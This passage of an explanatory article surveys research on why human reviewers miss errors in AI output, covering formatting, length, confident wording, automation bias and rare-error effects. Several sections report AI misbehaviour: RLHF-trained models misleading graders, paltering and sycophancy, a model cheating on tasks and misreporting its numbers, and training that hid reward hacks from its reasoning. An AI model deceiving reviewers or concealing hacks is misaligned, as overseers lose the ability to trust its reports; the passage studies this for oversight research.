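The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human grading. A model that is right 72% of the time is more useful than one that guesses, but its wrong answers could still be unusually convincing, and nobody has measured how often people would miss them.

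They found milder problems in the programming experiment. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have pushed the model towards dense code, which would explain why the programs were unreadable even if there was no pressure to get past graders. It would less easily explain why wrong programs passed the graders' tests, since training directly rewarded the model for passing simple tests.

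Wen and colleagues told their critics that they withheld information by design, because real graders also work with limited information. But their paper did not mention that information was missing, and a developer who wanted a model to read passages would normally show it the passages. The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. It is better evidence about reviewers, because whatever produced the trained model's arguments, people with the passage in front of them accepted about two thirds of its wrong answers.

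The flawed set-up also resembles some agent work. An agent may be unable to find the child's price on the museum's page, while its training rewards reports that satisfy people who never open that page. That agent is in much the same position as the model with the cut passages. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users, rather than from the paid annotators typical of RLHF.

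### Later evidence

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later looked for related effects in another setting by comparing a model before and after RLHF. RLHF increased the number of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80% of all responses. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also substantially increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. The comparison measured how often such language appeared, not how often readers accepted a false claim because of it.

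Another way to win approval is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after a user disputes it. If an agent gives way whenever a reviewer objects, questioning it about a transcript tells the reviewer little about whether the work was wrong. Training models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and make them more sycophantic, according to a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026).

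Researchers still have no settled way to identify which part of training produces a given habit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to let researchers test explanations like the one behind Wen and colleagues' study, rather than rely on how plausible they seem.

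In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher who writes as peralice (2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt models to cheat. The model cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automated grader had flagged, the model's accounts were so credible that the grader seemed to be wrong. Looking more closely, peralice found that the code used different numbers from those the model had reported, which changed what the solution did. This is one person's tentative report after a couple of days' work, and it doesn't show that training on approval made the accounts convincing.

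### When training removes the warning signs

Training can also make reviewers miss an error by removing evidence from the transcript, even if the final answer becomes no more convincing. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a model's written reasoning as a boon for safety researchers, who can read it for signs of trouble. In the museum run, the agent reveals in its reasoning that it guessed the child's price.

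Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Google used it to estimate how such training affects reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

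During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase applies to the same hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to 46. The 61% fall is therefore a change in the model's vocabulary, and is much larger than any decline in openly discussed hacks. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning and caught every hack mentioned there would have missed about four times as many hacks at the end as at the start.

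In a similar run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant after Google stopped making the reasoning visible. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, which wasn't just a side effect of longer training.

No human reviewers took part, so the figures describe the evidence available to reviewers, not how many hacks they would have missed. Polished writing also played no role. If similar training removed the sentence about half-price child passes from the museum run, the calculation and final report could remain unchanged. The tool output would still show the museum's page with no child price, but a reviewer would have to notice the gap without help from the agent's reasoning.

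## What formatting, explanation length and confident wording do

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training changed both the evidence in the answers and their polish. Other researchers have studied surface features more or less separately, including formatting, length, tone, citations and a finished appearance. These researchers measured different things, so their results are easy to confuse.

Suppose reviewers see the museum report in two versions, one with a table and one in plain prose, both giving the wrong total of €105. Researchers would measure preference by asking which version the reviewers would rather have received, and confidence by asking how likely the total is to be right. To measure error detection, they would ask reviewers to mark any mistakes, then compare the marks with the actual errors. A reviewer could prefer the table without trusting it more, or trust it more and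 still notice the guessed price.

### Formatting

Most research on formatting measures which replies people prefer. Much of it uses Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between two replies. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tested how much of that ranking reflects writing style. The ranking changed when they controlled for the length of the replies and their use of Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold type.

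Their method, style control, builds on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise votes into scores. Each model has a score s, and the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, so equal scores give 50%. Style control adds a term:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + w(f_A − f_B))

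Here f measures a style feature of each reply, such as its length or number of headings, and the weight w is how strongly voters favour that feature. A regression finds the scores and the weight that together best fit all the votes.

In this invented example, model X usually adds a table to its replies and model Y never does.

| Replies compared | Votes | Wins for X | Share for X |
|---|---|---|---|
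| Both in plain prose | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| X with a table, Y in plain prose | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| All | 500 | 285 | 57% |

X wins 57% of all votes, so an ordinary ranking puts it first. When both models write plain prose, X wins 45%, so style control puts Y first. Adding a table raises X's odds of winning from 0.82 (45 to 55) to 1.5 (60 to 40), a factor of 1.83. The weight w is the natural logarithm of that factor, about 0.61. If the two models were equally good, the reply with the table would win about 65% of votes (σ(0.61)).

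The regression's estimate for formatting includes the effects of anything that tends to accompany it. If a model adds tables mainly when it has found more facts, voters may be rewarding the facts, and style control will correct too much. LMArena's later extension, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adds emoji counts and sentiment to the style features. LMArena describes this analysis as observational and warns that positive replies may also be better.

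A vote is also weak evidence of whether the voter noticed an error. For *PARIKSHA* (2024), Watts, Gumma and colleagues collected 90,000 human judgments of answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages. When people had separately judged both answers in a pair to contain hallucinations (invented or false content), voters still picked a winner in 53% of pairs, although they could have declared a tie. They may have missed the errors, or seen them and chosen the less bad answer.

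Researchers can also isolate style by rewriting the same answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) first examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Because those answers also differed in content, the researchers had GPT-4o produce new pairs that differed mainly in one feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often as the reward models did.

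That is a strong human preference for lists, but participants were instructed to pay close attention to content and formatting, which may have increased it. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a much weaker preference for Markdown. Two annotators, Soumik and a volunteer, read 30 pairs of answers with matching content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose, and chose the one they would rather read and use. One annotator picked Markdown in 63% of pairs and the other in 50%, which together make 57% of the 60 verdicts.

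Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no preference. The real uncertainty is larger, because two people can't represent readers in general and one of them knew what the study was testing. They agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance.

Soumik also had five language models judge the same 30 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Markdown in 97% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 83% and Llama 3.3 70B in 73%. Only GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human figure. On the full set of pairs, the models' preference for Markdown was generally strongest for technical and factual questions and weakest for creative writing. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, which would justify some of the preference.

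Reward models have the same weakness. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on Chatbot Arena pairs where the stylistic cues pointed away from the answer people had chosen. The models' agreement with people ranged from only 20% to 51%. After they edited one model to rely less on style, its agreement rose from 20% to 56%.

By design, the pairs include only cases where people went against the cues, so they show that people sometimes resist style where models don't, but not how often this happens.

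Neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor Soumik asked people to find mistakes, so their results don't show whether a table or a list makes a wrong answer harder to catch.

### Explanation length

People tend to prefer longer answers, at least up to a point. In the comparisons that Watts and colleagues collected, voters slightly favoured the longer answer. The preference grew with the difference in length, then shrank once the difference passed 100 words.

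In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured confidence by asking 301 participants to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were right. Each participant saw 40 questions with answers, and the questions were either multiple-choice on academic subjects or short trivia. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

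The researchers also used the AUC to measure how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The hypothetical reviewer from the earlier sections, with a d′ of 1.1, would score about 0.78.

Participants scored 0.59 to 0.60 when they read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so those probabilities contained information about likely errors that participants could not get from the explanations.

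In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Participants were least confident in answers with no explanation and most confident in answers with long ones.

Longer explanations raised participants' confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and did not help them tell the two apart. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

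If reviewers accept every answer they think is at least 70% likely to be right, this extra confidence will make them accept more wrong answers and reject fewer right ones. In signal detection terms, c rises and d′ stays the same. This is an inference, because Steyvers and colleagues asked for probabilities, not verdicts.

Longer explanations usually contained more reasons, so length was also not purely a matter of presentation here. Readers with relevant knowledge might be able to test those reasons, but most of these participants had little. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Participants who rated their own knowledge highly were not reliably better at spotting wrong answers. Those who saw the trivia questions were told not to look anything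 up, whereas a transcript reviewer can usually open the tool output.

### Confident wording

The same experiment varied how sure each answer sounded. The researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal confidence. For all three models, participants' confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure".

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of wording that matches a model's internal confidence. They kept only the judgments where the two happened to match, such as "not sure" on an answer to which the model had assigned a low probability. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy than it had been with ordinary explanations, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation based on selected trials, since no participant used a system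 with matched wording.

Matched wording did not improve participants' own answers. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to replace it. A reviewer could still benefit, because a warning shows where to look. If the agent in the museum run had written "I'm not sure about the child's price", the reviewer would have known which number to check. This helps only when the model is uncertain, because an agent that is confidently wrong would give no warning.

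Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured error detection directly. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. One hidden instruction told the models to be cautious and uncertain, as if they did not know the topic, and another told them to write authoritatively and persuasively.

Crowdworkers then marked errors in the outputs, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Since changing the tone might also change how many errors the outputs actually contained, the three researchers checked a sample themselves.

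| Tone | Outputs where crowdworkers marked a factual error | Outputs where the researchers marked one | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the crowdworkers' figure by the researchers' figure, which gives the crowdworkers' detection rate if all their marks were correct. Any false alarms would make the true rate lower. Even with no false alarms, crowdworkers would have missed most of the factual errors in ordinary outputs and nearly all of those in assertive ones.

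Hosking and colleagues checked 300 outputs for each type of error, or about 60 per writing style, so their percentages could easily be off by ten points. The crowdworkers' 2.2% is about seven outputs in 300. But crowdworkers also marked fewer errors in more assertive outputs when the researchers grouped the outputs by how assertive people thought they were, instead of by the style the instructions asked for.

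Besides differing in tone from the assertive outputs, the cautious ones tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims, which may have made each claim easier to check. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals, which the main analysis excluded, from 3.5% to 24%. The published rates don't separate hits from false alarms, so they can't show whether assertive writing made crowdworkers less discerning (a lower d′) or just less willing to object (a higher c).

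Hosking and colleagues also found that one bad impression can affect unrelated judgments. To test attention, they sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different question. Crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though neither fault depends on the question. A good first impression, such as a confident opening, might similarly make later claims seem sounder, but this test looked only at bad impressions.

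Assertive answers also received higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Training on such ratings could therefore make models more assertive, and Hosking and colleagues found tentative evidence that it does. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. The models differed in other ways too, so RLHF may not be the cause.

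### Citations and apparent expertise

Vocabulary, formal structure or references can make a text seem authoritative. Hosking and colleagues tested vocabulary with two further instructions, one asking for short, simple words and the other for technical terms and long words. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simple outputs and 4.4% of the complex ones, a difference too small to show that technical language hides errors.

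The evidence on structure and references is weaker. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged four chatbots' answers to a total of 23 prompts over three rounds. The evaluators tended to treat long, formally structured answers with many references as more credible. Some gave good marks to answers with irrelevant sources or broken links.

The last round included prompts about things that did not exist. In response to one about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education, Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter but then listed changes to it, and none of the evaluators objected to the list. In response to another, Gemini described the outcomes of a nonexistent summit in Brussels and cited credible sources that covered the summit's supposed topics but not the summit.

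These observations concern error detection, but they come from three people, all members of the research team. The researchers also did not vary length, structure or references separately, and answers with more references were often longer and more detailed. The study therefore suggests that evaluators use these cues, but it does not measure the effect of any one of them.

Unlike tone, references are something a reviewer can check. The line "All prices from the museum's website" in the invented report works like a citation. The website exists and lists the adult price, so the line looks sound until somebody searches the page for the child's price. Explanatory comments on code assertions and green check marks in a trace viewer can also make it seem that the checking is already done.

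### Finished-looking products

A complete document or a working app may discourage questions simply because it looks finished. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a pattern that fits this idea, based on 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. A language model screened each conversation for 11 behaviours, such as checking a fact or stating a goal.

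In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as an app, a document or a piece of code. Users in these conversations were more likely than users in the other conversations to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5) and provide examples (13.4). But they were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1).

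Accepting the first draft doesn't easily explain why users asked fewer questions about Claude's reasoning when it produced artifacts. Users refined artifacts more often than other replies, by 9.7 percentage points, and across the whole sample, conversations in which users refined the work over several rounds were 5.6 times as likely to include such questions.

The study measured users' visible checking, not their preferences, confidence or error detection. Anthropic did not record whether the artifacts contained errors, so the figures can't show that users missed more of them.

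The comparison is also observational, because users chose their own tasks. Someone designing a web page may have fewer facts to check than someone asking about a medical condition, so the two groups could behave differently even if the finished look had no effect. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to give everyone the same content and randomly assign whether each person sees it as a finished product or as ordinary chat text.

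Anthropic also notes that people may check artifacts in ways the study could not measure, such as running the code, testing the app or showing a draft to a colleague. Suppose 15% of users check the work whether or not the conversation produces an artifact, but a quarter of those who check an artifact do so only outside the chat. The measured rate for artifacts would then be about 11%, nearly 4 points lower, which is about the size of the drop in fact-checking that Anthropic observed.

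## Why people check less when a system is usually right

Reviewers may also skip checks because an agent has been right before, regardless of how its reports look. Someone who has approved forty correct museum quotes from the same agent has a reason besides the neat table to approve the forty-first.

Psychologists use two overlapping terms for this. Complacency means watching a system less closely than the task requires because one expects it to work. Automation bias means relying on a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, aviation researchers first described automation bias, and medical researchers later documented it among clinicians using software that advises them.

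A person makes an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, the museum agent gives no warning about the missing child price, and the reviewer never notices the gap. An error of commission is following the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the reviewer has seen "ask at the ticket desk" on the price page and still tells the family to bring €105.

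### From control rooms to decision aids

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in process plants and on flight decks, where engineers had automated much of the work and left people to watch for faults. Bainbridge argued that operators won't monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

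The operator's task is also contradictory. A company automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge concluded that since the operator can't recheck every decision at the machine's speed, the most anyone can expect is a judgment of whether the decisions seem acceptable. For example, a price of €21 for a child's museum pass would seem acceptable whether or not it was correct.

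Researchers mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model that links them through attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. If that holds for transcripts, a reviewer who approves agents' work between other jobs should miss more errors than one who does nothing else.

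*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how far people will follow a system that starts well. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

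| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestion was only a category on a scale, so fluent prose can't explain the drop. But every radiologist saw the same ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much of their deference came from that record and how much they would have given any AI product. Part of each gap also exists because correct suggestions helped the radiologists.

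### Rare errors

A reliable system also makes errors harder to find because they are rare, even for reviewers who don't trust it. People searching for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. Wolfe and colleagues reported this in visual search in 2005, and psychologists call it the prevalence effect. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises the usual pattern as a drop in both hits and false alarms, which suggests that people demand more evidence before reporting a target (a higher criterion, c) and give up searching sooner.

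*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The experimenters told them the proportion of cancerous cells before each block of images and gave no feedback during the main part. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

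When Epping and colleagues combined seven students' judgments by majority vote, the group missed a larger share of the rare cells than individuals did. Voting improves on individuals only when each is right more than half the time. If three people are each right 48.9% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right 48.4% of the time. So if most reviewers would miss a certain kind of error, having more of them vote won't help catch it.

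Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. In every condition, 20% of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. People also labeled a separate stream of images on which they received feedback, and the researchers set the share showing cancerous cells in that stream at either 20% or 50%. People missed fewer cancerous cells when the share was 50%, so their recent experience affected their judgments even though the target was equally common in the work itself.

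Some of these misses are hasty responses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people speed up when targets are rare, and that they often catch their own mistakes if they can correct their last answer. Being able to reopen a transcript may help reviewers in the same way, but not if they never opened the tool output that contained the evidence.

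An error can also be rare because it is one type among many. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed searches from Airport Scanner, an app in which people look for banned items in luggage. The data covered about 200 million trials, enough to show that players were especially likely to miss extremely rare items. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, Mitroff explained that searchers seem to track how often each item appears and to stop prioritising those that almost never do. In mammography, cancer may be present in about one scan in a hundred, but a particular sign of it can be ten times rarer.

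Agents' mistakes are similarly varied. Rahman and colleagues needed 78 types to classify the mistakes in their study, so even if one run in ten contains a mistake, a reviewer may see a particular type, such as a guessed price, only once in several hundred runs. However, none of these experiments used transcripts, and reading a long log differs from scanning an image.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

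Errors in a language model's advice can sound reasonable. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how wrong advice from a model affects physicians' diagnoses. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

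The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, the planned errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them. Physicians chose whether to look at the recommendations and could also use ordinary medical resources. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

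Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Their scores took into account the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
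| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If these averages cover all six cases and the planted errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in each altered case. Participants made these errors of commission even though they had recently been taught to look for them and were free to ignore the advice.

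The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy below its baseline. The physicians in Pakistan also weren't responding to a good record within the trial, because half of the altered group's recommendations were wrong. They must have trusted the AI before the trial began, or found the errors convincing on their own.

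Physicians also miss errors when reviewing is their only task. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the mistakes, and that they caught missing information about as often as false statements.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases again contained errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, averaged from the assessments of three different language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the group saw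 both together, the trial doesn't show whether knowing how often the model was wrong in general helped, or only knowing which cases looked doubtful.

### When skipping a check makes sense

Checking costs time, and a reviewer who checks everything from a nearly perfect system wastes most of it. A simple rule says to check only if

probability of an error × chance of catching it × loss if it gets through > cost of checking

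Suppose 2% of an agent's reports are wrong, a review catches half of the errors, and each missed error costs $1,000. A review then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $10 on average. If it takes $15 of somebody's time, the reviewer should approve the report unread. (The rule assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss, and it ignores the cost of needless objections, which would make reviewing less worthwhile still.)

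The answer is sensitive to the first two numbers, which reviewers rarely know.

| Errors | Chance of catching one | Average saving | Worth a $15 review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | $10 | No |
| 4% | 50% | $20 | Yes |
| 2% | 80% | $16 | Just |
| 4% | 30% | $12 | No |

A reviewer who believes the error rate is 2% when it is really 4% will skip reviews that are worth doing. In 100 reports there would be four errors, and spending $1,500 on review would catch two of them and save $2,000. Reviewers can easily make this mistake in good faith. If they catch half of the errors and never hear about the rest, an agent that is wrong 4% of the time will appear to be wrong 2% of the time, and the errors they missed will be part of the reason they check less.

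Reviewers who misjudge the second number, the share of errors they catch, can check too much or too little. If they think they catch 80% of errors but really catch 50%, they will pay $15 for a review worth $10. If they underestimate their catch rate, they will skip reviews that would have been worth more than they cost. In the last row of the table, the agent makes twice as many errors as in the first row, but reviewing still isn't worthwhile because the errors are harder to spot. Wen and colleagues' graders were in roughly this position after the model's training made its wrong answers more convincing. A reviewer in that row would benefit more from a different check, such as opening the museum's page or phoning the ticket desk, than from trying to read more carefully.

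The rule also doesn't specify whose loss counts. If a customer bears the $1,000 loss, a reviewer who considers only their own time will never check. This is one reason researchers have tested whether accountability makes people check more.

The prevalence effect can be sensible for similar reasons. If a miss and a needless objection are equally bad, the hypothetical reviewer from the earlier sections, with a d′ of 1.1, should try to make the fewest mistakes. That means objecting to 71% of wrong reports when half of all reports are wrong, but to only about 7% when one in ten is. If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless objection, the reviewer should object to 71% of wrong reports even when only one in ten is wrong. High miss rates for rare errors therefore aren't proof of carelessness unless misses also do serious harm, as they do in cancer screening.

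Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, extends the argument from whether to check to how long. In this model, a draft contains an error with probability q. If the error is there, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance that it remains unfound after V minutes shrinks as e^(−V/κ). Fixing an error costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later on. Another minute of checking is worth spending only while it saves more than a minute on average. That stops being true when the chance that an unfound error remains has fallen to

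q† = κ/(c − R)

The best checking time is therefore κ ln(q/q†), or zero if q is already below q†. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, a worker should check each for about 12 minutes, which leaves errors in about 0.85% of them. If the system improves and only 5% are wrong, the worker should check each for about 9 minutes, which still leaves errors in about 0.85%. In this model, a better system saves time without making the finished work more accurate, until it is good enough to use unchecked.

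Suppose a worker believes the error rate is 1% when it is actually 10%. This worker checks for less than a minute and lets errors through in 8.5% of drafts. That saves about 12 minutes per draft at first but loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody deals with the extra errors. A worker who is ten times too suspicious loses only 7 minutes, so with these numbers it is much safer to be too suspicious than too trusting. The exact figures depend on how detection improves with time. When Lijo tried other patterns of improvement, the share of errors that got through was no longer constant, but workers who trusted the system too much still never did better work.

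A reviewer also needs to see a long record of correct work to know that checking is unnecessary. Lijo calculates that someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. By the same formula, the ten correct suggestions that the radiologists in Dratsch's study saw first were compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

Checking takes effort, which is a good reason not to treat every drop in checking as a bias. But that doesn't excuse the radiologists or the physicians unless they had reason to think that errors were rare or that mistakes in an experiment didn't matter. The second is quite possible. Lijo discusses a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants who used AI on a task it handled badly finished faster and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much, or correctly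 judged that little was at stake. To find out which, Lijo suggests telling some participants the model's error rate or varying the stakes.

### Separating the record from the writing

A system's record and its polish can both lead people to check less, but for different reasons. Reviewers would still check less if an agent's reports were ungrammatical plain text, provided they had usually been right. Polish could affect a reviewer on the first report, before the agent has any record. A visible failure might make reviewers check more for a while because it damages the record, even if the writing stays just as good.

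Epping and colleagues' experiments isolate the effect of rarity well, because images of cells contain no writing. The studies by Steyvers and colleagues and by Hosking and colleagues varied wording or length without deliberately changing the system's track record. The physician trial isolates neither effect. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial raises the question of how vulnerable doctors are to a "fluency trap", but the researchers varied whether the advice was correct, not how fluently it was written. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that fluent language plausibly increases automation bias, but that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

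Lijo had an AI model check AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures, against companies' official filings. The experiment varied only the error rate that the reviewer was given for the drafting model. When that rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Differences in the writing can't explain this result, but people might respond less strongly than an AI reviewer to a stated error rate.

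The most direct test with people would vary a system's track record and the polish of its output in the same experiment. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, varied two factors together in this way to study a different question. They gave 214 university teachers the same student paper with one of four reports from a fictitious AI detector. The report put the share of AI-written text at either 7% or 87%, and either highlighted some sentences in red for review or didn't. Teachers who saw the higher figure gave the paper lower marks. For several measures, including the percentage mark and originality, the effect of the figure also depended on the highlighting, which could not have been found by testing each factor in a separate experiment.

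Researchers studying agent transcripts could first show reviewers a series of reports, with 2% wrong for some reviewers and 20% wrong for others, and then tell them which ones were wrong. Everyone would then judge the same new set of right and wrong reports, polished for half of the reviewers and plain for the other half. If polish works by making errors seem less likely, its effect should shrink when reviewers know the agent's true error rate. If it works by making errors harder to see, knowing the rate should change how willing reviewers are to object, but polish should still make them worse at telling right reports from wrong ones.

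## What programmers miss when an AI's code looks finished

A programmer reviewing an agent's code can run it as well as read it. If it crashes, the failure is obvious however tidy the code looks. Silent defects are harder to catch, because the program runs and passes the tests provided but gives wrong results in a situation that nobody tried.

### Six tasks with a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch such defects. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom said they paid close attention only after something had gone wrong. One recalled that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it".

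They then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. In every task, an agent wrote one function, such as one that adds up members' charges. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

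Each participant saw three kinds of code, twice each. One kind was correct. Another contained a silent defect and passed the checks. The third had a blatant defect, such as returning nothing, so it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

Participants readily spotted the blatant defects, but they fixed the silent ones in only 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 34 of the 43 attempts where the silent defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first three tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the last three). These ratings aren't probabilities, so they don't measure exactly how overconfident participants were, but they were a poor guide to which programs were faulty.

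Participants were better at judging their own effort. Sixteen fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the defect they fixed. They seem to have noticed when they checked less than usual, but this barely affected their confidence in the result.

The programmers also spent longer on the defects they fixed, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8 for those they missed. Some of that time must have gone into repairing and retesting the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they searched. They spent 62% of their time on fixed defects without typing, compared with 43% on missed ones, possibly because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish fixed defects from missed ones.

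Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Where the checking stopped

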